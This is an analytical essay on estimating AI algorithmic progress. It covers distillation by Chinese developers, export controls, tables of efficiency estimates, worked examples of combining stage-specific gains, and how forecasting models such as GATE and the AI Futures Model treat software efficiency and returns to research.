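If Chinese models fall further behind, it will be hard to attribute the change to a single cause. The US Commerce Department tightened its rules on renting computing capacity to Chinese firms in the autumn, and on 16 November Washington announced further limits on chip sales. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites a Reuters report that Zhipu delayed releases because it had less access to advanced chips. The article forecasts that the lag will grow to as much as nine months, and attributes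 this to both chip controls and limits on distillation. The revised Intelligence Index also made Chinese models look further behind, before either restriction had much time to take effect.

### How much of the catching up distillation explains

American officials and Chinese developers disagree about how much of the progress so far came from distillation. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, another Reuters report, quotes a US official as saying that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations told Reuters that it was only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Tom's Hardware reports that several leading Chinese firms deny that distillation was behind their gains.

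The size of the base models supports the developers to some extent. Distilling a rival's answers doesn't supply a new model design or the systems needed to pre-train a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Michiel Bakker, a researcher at MIT and Google DeepMind, thought distillation alone could not explain Kimi K3's results. Mowshowitz thinks distillation from Claude clearly contributed but explains nowhere near all of the results. He attributes many of the model's gains to its size.

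Lambert thinks constant distillation from the best closed models probably explains a large part of how firms with less compute caught up. But he expects distillation to matter less as RL grows, because a model trained by RL learns more from its own attempts than from a teacher's answers. If he is right, restrictions on distillation will hurt these firms less than they would have in 2024, and a shortage of compute for RL will hurt them more.

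ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, provides a rough comparison because its founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff in July 2026 not to distil any models except ByteDance's own. According to the newsletter AI Under Heaven, The Information reported that the company wanted to avoid trouble with the White House, and the Chinese outlet LatePost reported that Zhang thought distillation could at best keep closing the gap with the leaders and would make it difficult to overtake them.

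Zhang also acknowledged that ByteDance was falling behind as a result, which suggests that distillation was giving its Chinese competitors a real advantage. ByteDance can tolerate falling behind because it has other income, but a start-up that has to sell access to its models may not be able to. The comparison is imperfect because ByteDance had banned the distillation of closed models as early as 2023, so the July announcement may have changed less than it seemed to.

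## What happens when the separate gains are combined into one rate

Forecasts usually need one number for algorithmic progress, and several published numbers are close to one another. Steven Byrnes lists three in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Epoch AI reported that the compute needed for a given result in pre-training halves about every 8 months. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that efficiency improves about fourfold a year, which is a halving every 6 months, and his guess seems to include software that makes better use of a company's chips. *The Price of Progress* gives threefold a year, or a halving every 7½ months, for running finished models. Because the three rates cover different things, their agreement is weak evidence for any of them.

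### The estimates side by side

| Estimate | Stage covered | Compute counted | Performance measure | Reference method | Result | Rate or single step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | All training of image classifiers | Training run | AlexNet's accuracy | AlexNet | 44-fold in seven years, or 1.7 a year | Rate (catch-up) |
| Ho and colleagues | Pre-training | Parameters and tokens, without repeats | Prediction loss | Typical methods of a reference year | 3 a year | Rate |
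| Gundlach and colleagues | Pre-training on fixed data | Training run | Prediction loss | LSTM | About 3,360-fold by 2023, or 2.1 a year | Rate, while compute grows |
| Patel and Han | Pre-training, methods and data | Training run, up to 10^19 FLOP | Ten mostly multiple-choice tests | Method and data of 2019 | 1.57 a year | Rate, at fixed compute |
| Davidson and colleagues | Post-training techniques | Pre-training | Tests suited to each technique | Models without the technique | 5 to 30 each | Single steps |
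| Ho and Berg | Reasoning training | Pre-training | Science and mathematics tests | GPT models without reasoning | About 10 | Single step |
| Khatri and colleagues | RL | GPU-hours of RL | Pass rate on mathematics problems | Earlier RL recipes | Varies with the pass rate | Neither |
| DeepSeek's R1 students | Distillation | Student's pre-training | MATH-500; GPQA Diamond | Ordinary Qwen2.5 models | 48; 2 to 5 | Single step |
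| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Whole models | Mostly pre-training | 38 benchmarks | Earlier record-setting models | 6 a year | Rate |
| Scher | Whole models | Mostly pre-training | Index of ten benchmarks | First model to reach each score | 16 a year (median) | Rate (catch-up) |
| *The Price of Progress* | Use of finished models | Price of inference | Science and mathematics tests | Earlier open-weight models | 3 a year | Rate |

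Whole models improve partly through reasoning training, so multiplying the Rosetta Stone rate of 6 by the tenfold gain from reasoning would count some improvement twice. Estimates for whole models also differ. Besides 6 and 16, Anson Ho's list for Epoch AI includes a 2025 estimate by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker of a factor of 3 a year, with a 95% interval from 2 to 40.

### What one rate takes for granted

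A single annual factor would be exact if the separate gains multiplied, were the same at every scale, arrived at a steady pace, applied to the same capability and were available to every developer. The evidence contradicts all five conditions.

In Patel and Han's experiment, newer methods and newer data together gave only about a third of the gain that multiplying their separate gains would predict. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar shortfall when they compared LSTMs with modern transformers. They still estimated a rough small-scale total by multiplying their measured gain of 7.9x by published estimates for mixture of experts (2x), better datasets (3x) and better tokenisers (1.6x), which gives about 76x. If those gains overlap too, the true total is lower.

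The switch to transformers violates the condition about scale. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the whole algorithmic gain at 10^16 FLOP is perhaps 20-fold, which is less than the 32-fold hardware gain from ten years of Moore's law, the doubling of chip density about every two years. RL methods that raise the ceiling are a more extreme case, because no amount of RL compute lets the old method reach some of their pass rates.

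Reasoning training gave a roughly tenfold gain within months, so progress is also uneven. This matters less over a decade, because a forecast can average over a few such jumps, but a one-year forecast depends mostly on whether another jump happens that year.

The compute saved can depend heavily on which capability is measured. Distillation, for example, saved far more on MATH-500 than on GPQA Diamond. Some improvements don't fit this kind of ratio. Byrnes cites designs that use less memory when a model reads long documents. The first, from 2019, made long documents practical but somewhat reduced quality, and later versions recovered most of the loss. He couldn't find a figure for the equivalent saving in compute.

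Distillation also does not meet the condition that every developer can obtain the gain. It does little to improve the best model available, and developers who are behind can lose access to it, as they partly did when Anthropic tightened its safeguards in October 2026. If a firm that depends on a rival's outputs loses access to them, the compute it needs for a given result could rise.

### A cheaper method for one stage

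Suppose that a new RL method gets the same result from a tenth of the RL compute and leaves pre-training unchanged. (The figures in this example are invented.) If s is RL's share of the training budget and g is the gain in RL, total training compute falls by a factor of

1 / (1 − s + s/g)

| RL's share of the budget | Total compute afterwards, if it was 100 before | Overall gain |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95.5 | 1.05 |
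| 50% | 55 | 1.8 |

Even if a new method meant that RL needed no compute, the overall gain would be a factor of only 1.05 in the first case and 2 in the second. Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law.

The same invention therefore produces a much larger overall gain for a developer that spends half its training budget on RL, as some may now do, than it did when RL took a twentieth of the budget. A forecaster who saw the overall gain rise from 1.05 to 1.8 might conclude that research had sped up, even though the RL method improved tenfold both times. An estimate that counted only pre-training compute would show no saving in either case.

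The next invention can also save less compute. If the second developer keeps aiming for the same result, RL now accounts for only 9% of its remaining compute, and another tenfold gain in RL would reduce the total by a factor of 1.09. These factors are minimums, because a developer may do better by moving more of its compute to the stage that has become more efficient.

### A gain that grows with compute

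In a second invented example, two firms start out equal. Methods available to both make training 1.5 times as efficient each year. A further efficiency gain, like that of transformers over LSTMs, grows in proportion to training compute raised to the power 0.35. One firm quadruples its compute every year, while the other keeps its compute constant.

The growing firm's efficiency improves by 1.5 × 4^0.35, or about 2.4 times a year, while the other firm's improves 1.5 times.

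| After three years | Growing firm | Firm with constant compute |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 64 | 1 |
| Efficiency | About 14 | 3.4 |
| Effective compute | About 930 | 3.4 |

The exponent is realistic for a comparison with LSTMs. If compute grows 4.2 times a year, the exponent implies a 65% annual gain from scale, close to the 63% that Gundlach and colleagues calculate.

A forecaster who had studied only the growing firm would report a rate of 2.4 and overestimate the other firm's efficiency more than fourfold after three years. The rate would also be wrong for the growing firm if its compute growth slowed. If its compute grew only 1.5 times a year, its efficiency would improve about 1.7 times a year, and its effective compute would rise 17-fold in three years. A forecaster using the fixed rate of 2.4 would expect a 49-fold rise.

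No one could detect this error from the growing firm's records alone. A 2.4-fold annual gain is equally consistent with methods that improve at that rate regardless of scale and with methods that never improve but whose gains depend on scale with an exponent of 0.64. If compute stopped growing, progress would continue at 2.4 times a year under the first explanation and stop under the second.

### What the choice of rate does to a forecast

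The years it takes for effective compute to rise 1,000-fold depend on the algorithmic rate and on what happens to compute:

| Algorithmic progress per year | Compute grows fourfold a year | Compute stays constant |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 3.9 years | 17 years |
| 3 | 2.8 years | 6.3 years |
| 10 | 1.9 years | 3 years |

Using the highest rate instead of the lowest halves the wait if compute keeps growing, but cuts it from 17 years to 3 if compute stays fixed. The choice of rate therefore matters most for questions about limits on compute. The historical estimates are least reliable for those questions because they come from a period when compute grew quickly.

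Forecasts have already changed because of this number. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated when developers would have enough effective compute for artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual work). Her median was about 2050. Ho's essay for Epoch AI cites the blogger Scott Alexander's argument that this may have been more than a decade too late because Cotra underestimated algorithmic progress. Tom Davidson's later model originally gave 2040. Both compute and algorithms then improved faster than he expected, and according to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the updated version of his model gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

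Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* takes its starting rate from another field, image recognition, where the estimate is about 2.5 times a year. It then multiplies the growth rate by a factor from an internal poll, to allow for faster or slower progress towards more general systems.

### Algorithmic progress in three forecasting models

Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues' *GATE* (2025) is an economic model from Epoch AI. Investment buys compute, AI automates a growing share of work, and the extra output pays for more investment. One term, S, represents software efficiency and multiplies all the compute in the economy. Its growth rate is

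θ · S^(−φ) · I^λ

where I is annual spending on software research and θ sets the overall pace. The model puts φ at 0.32, so each doubling of efficiency slows further growth by about 20%. It puts λ at 0.14, so doubling the research budget speeds growth up by only about 10%. To keep efficiency growing at a constant rate, spending would have to rise nearly fivefold each time efficiency doubled. Growth starts at 70% a year, roughly a doubling if it compounds continuously, and slows further as S approaches an assumed maximum.

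This equation doesn't include the size of the training run, so S would keep rising if compute stopped growing and research spending continued. Gundlach and colleagues cite *GATE* as an example of forecasts that assume smooth gains at every level of compute. *GATE* acknowledges the problem in an appendix, giving the example of an innovation that yields a twofold saving in a tiny model and a tenfold saving in an enormous one. It also notes that distillation does more to reduce the cost of existing capabilities than to add new ones. It keeps the single term as a useful approximation.

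The AI Futures Model, from December 2025, forecasts when AI could take over programming and then the rest of AI research. It also multiplies training compute by one term for software efficiency. Research effort drives that term, and this effort depends on labour, compute for experiments, and skill at choosing which experiments to run. To estimate how much effective compute it would take to automate programming, the model extends a trend, measured by the organisation METR, in the length of tasks AI can complete.

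In most of the model's simulations, software contributes more than half of the progress towards AGI. The model has no separate term for better data, because AI Futures Project assumes that data improves in proportion to algorithms. This assumption matters because better data gave the larger gain in Patel and Han's experiment. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, guesses that modelling data separately would push the dates back a little.

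In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), algorithmic progress depends on compute for experiments. The growth rate of algorithmic efficiency A is proportional to

A^(−β) · E^λ

where E is the compute used for research and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find. If E grows steadily, A settles at a growth rate of λ/β times that of E, so halving the growth of compute eventually halves the growth of algorithms too.

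The paper estimates algorithmic progress at about 3.5 times a year. If growth in both training and research compute slowed from four times a year to two, algorithmic progress would fall to about 1.9 times a year, and growth in effective compute would fall from 14 times a year to less than 4. A forecaster who assumed that algorithmic progress stayed at 3.5 would expect effective compute to grow 7 times a year. The main version of the model leaves out research labour, so it assumes that AI researchers could not accelerate progress without more chips.

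Some practical evidence supports tying progress to experiments. Ho cites Alex Paino, who helped pre-train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations look good in small models but fail in large ones. Developers can learn which ones fail only by running large experiments.

### Returns to AI research

Whether AI could speed up its own improvement on a fixed stock of chips depends on r, the returns to software research. Each doubling of cumulative research effort multiplies efficiency by 2^r. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. When r is above 1, the next doubling of efficiency needs less than twice the cumulative effort, so it comes sooner than the last. When r is below 1, progress slows down.

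Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* puts r between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2, and gives about a 60% chance that progress would accelerate. Forecasters can estimate r from past growth:

r = ln(annual gain in efficiency) / ln(annual growth in accumulated research effort)

Suppose, for illustration, that accumulated effort grows 2.5 times a year. The result then depends on the measured rate of progress and on how much of it came from larger training runs, as a share of the logarithmic gain:

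| Annual gain in efficiency | Share credited to growth in compute | r |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | None | 1.2 |
| 10 | None | 2.5 |
| 10 | Half | 1.3 |
| 3 | Half | 0.6 |

Raising the rate from 3 to 10 multiplies r by ln 10 / ln 3, or about 2.1, however fast research effort grows. Ho describes the increase as "several-fold", which is more than this ratio supports. Crediting 60% of the tenfold gain to compute would bring r back down to 1.

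If the share were 88%, as in Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction, r would be only 0.3 even at ten times a year. That is probably too low, because researchers had to invent the transformer before larger runs could increase its benefit, and the reconstruction leaves out data and post-training. Ho thinks progress through better data, such as new RL tasks, may depend less on larger runs. After weighing both corrections in his essay for Epoch AI, he now considers runaway progress less likely, but still gives about a 15% chance that software could improve 100,000-fold in one year.

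Using one efficiency figure for r also assumes that training and inference become more efficient at the same rate. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* points out that better algorithms can provide more copies of a model, faster copies or more intelligent ones. These could affect research very differently.

The rate also determines how many years of progress a software gain represents. Forethought estimates that efficiency could improve by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) after AI takes over AI research. It counts this as 6 to 16 years of progress because effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year. If algorithms alone improved tenfold a year and compute grew fourfold, effective compute would grow fortyfold a year, and the same gain would represent only about 4 to 10 years.

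### The case for keeping one rate

A single rate is easy to understand, and so is its effect on a forecast. More detailed models need more numbers, many of which nobody has measured. AI Futures Project acknowledges that only some of its parameters are based on data and that the others are intuitive guesses. Its December 2025 model pushed back its median forecast for full automation of programming by about three to five years. Most of that shift came from changes in how it modelled AI's contribution to research, rather than from new evidence.

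People can also use a single rate to make predictions that can be checked, such as how much compute a future model will need to reach a given score. Scher's forecast for September 2026 was specific enough to test, but a change in the index made it difficult to test. Separate rates for pre-training and RL would be harder to check while companies keep their budgets for each stage private.

Errors in explaining the gains may also cancel out in the forecast. In the invented example of two firms, the growing firm's effective compute rises almost tenfold a year whether the forecaster attributes the gain to time or to scale. Byrnes finds it very confusing to count an old invention's growing advantage as new progress. It is a confusing way to describe research, but it works for forecasting as long as compute keeps growing at the same pace.

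This defence fails when the pattern of spending changes. RL's share of training compute has risen sharply and can't keep rising at that pace, export controls limit the chips that Chinese firms can buy, and many policy proposals would limit compute. A forecast for those cases needs to separate the sources of the gain.

### Separate rates and a rate that depends on scale

A forecaster with a separate rate for each stage would divide each stage's compute by its own gain and add the results. If pre-training became three times as efficient and RL ten times, a developer that split its compute equally between them would need about 4.6 times less in total, and one that spent 5% on RL would need about 3.1 times less. Multiplying the two gains would wrongly give 30. Adding the stages separately requires an annual rate for RL, which nobody has measured. It also treats the stages as independent, although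 a better base model can make RL more productive.

A forecaster can treat inference separately without splitting training into parts. *GATE* does this by letting extra inference compute substitute for training compute, within limits. In one of its examples, 100 times as much inference compute raises capability as much as a tenfold larger training run. Reasoning models could then improve through longer answers without the forecast counting those gains as reductions in the compute needed for training.

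To make the gain depend on scale, forecasters need at least one more number, the exponent on compute. Estimating it requires comparing old and new methods at several scales, preferably far above the 10^17 or 10^18 FLOP of existing experiments. Comparing firms with different budgets in the same year would be cheaper, but it would be subject to the selection bias Whitfill identified. Until better measurements exist, forecasters could run each forecast twice, once with the full rate and once with only the part that a developer with constant compute would get.

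The distinction between frontier and catch-up progress is easier to apply, since rough estimates of catch-up already exist. Suppose the first model with a dangerous capability takes 10^26 FLOP to train, and a government wants to know when a developer with 10^24 FLOP could match it. If the compute needed falls by a factor of 3 each year, matching it takes 4.2 years. At Scher's median of 16, it takes 1.7 years. The faster rate is the safer assumption for that question, but it is wrong for predicting when the first such model will appear.
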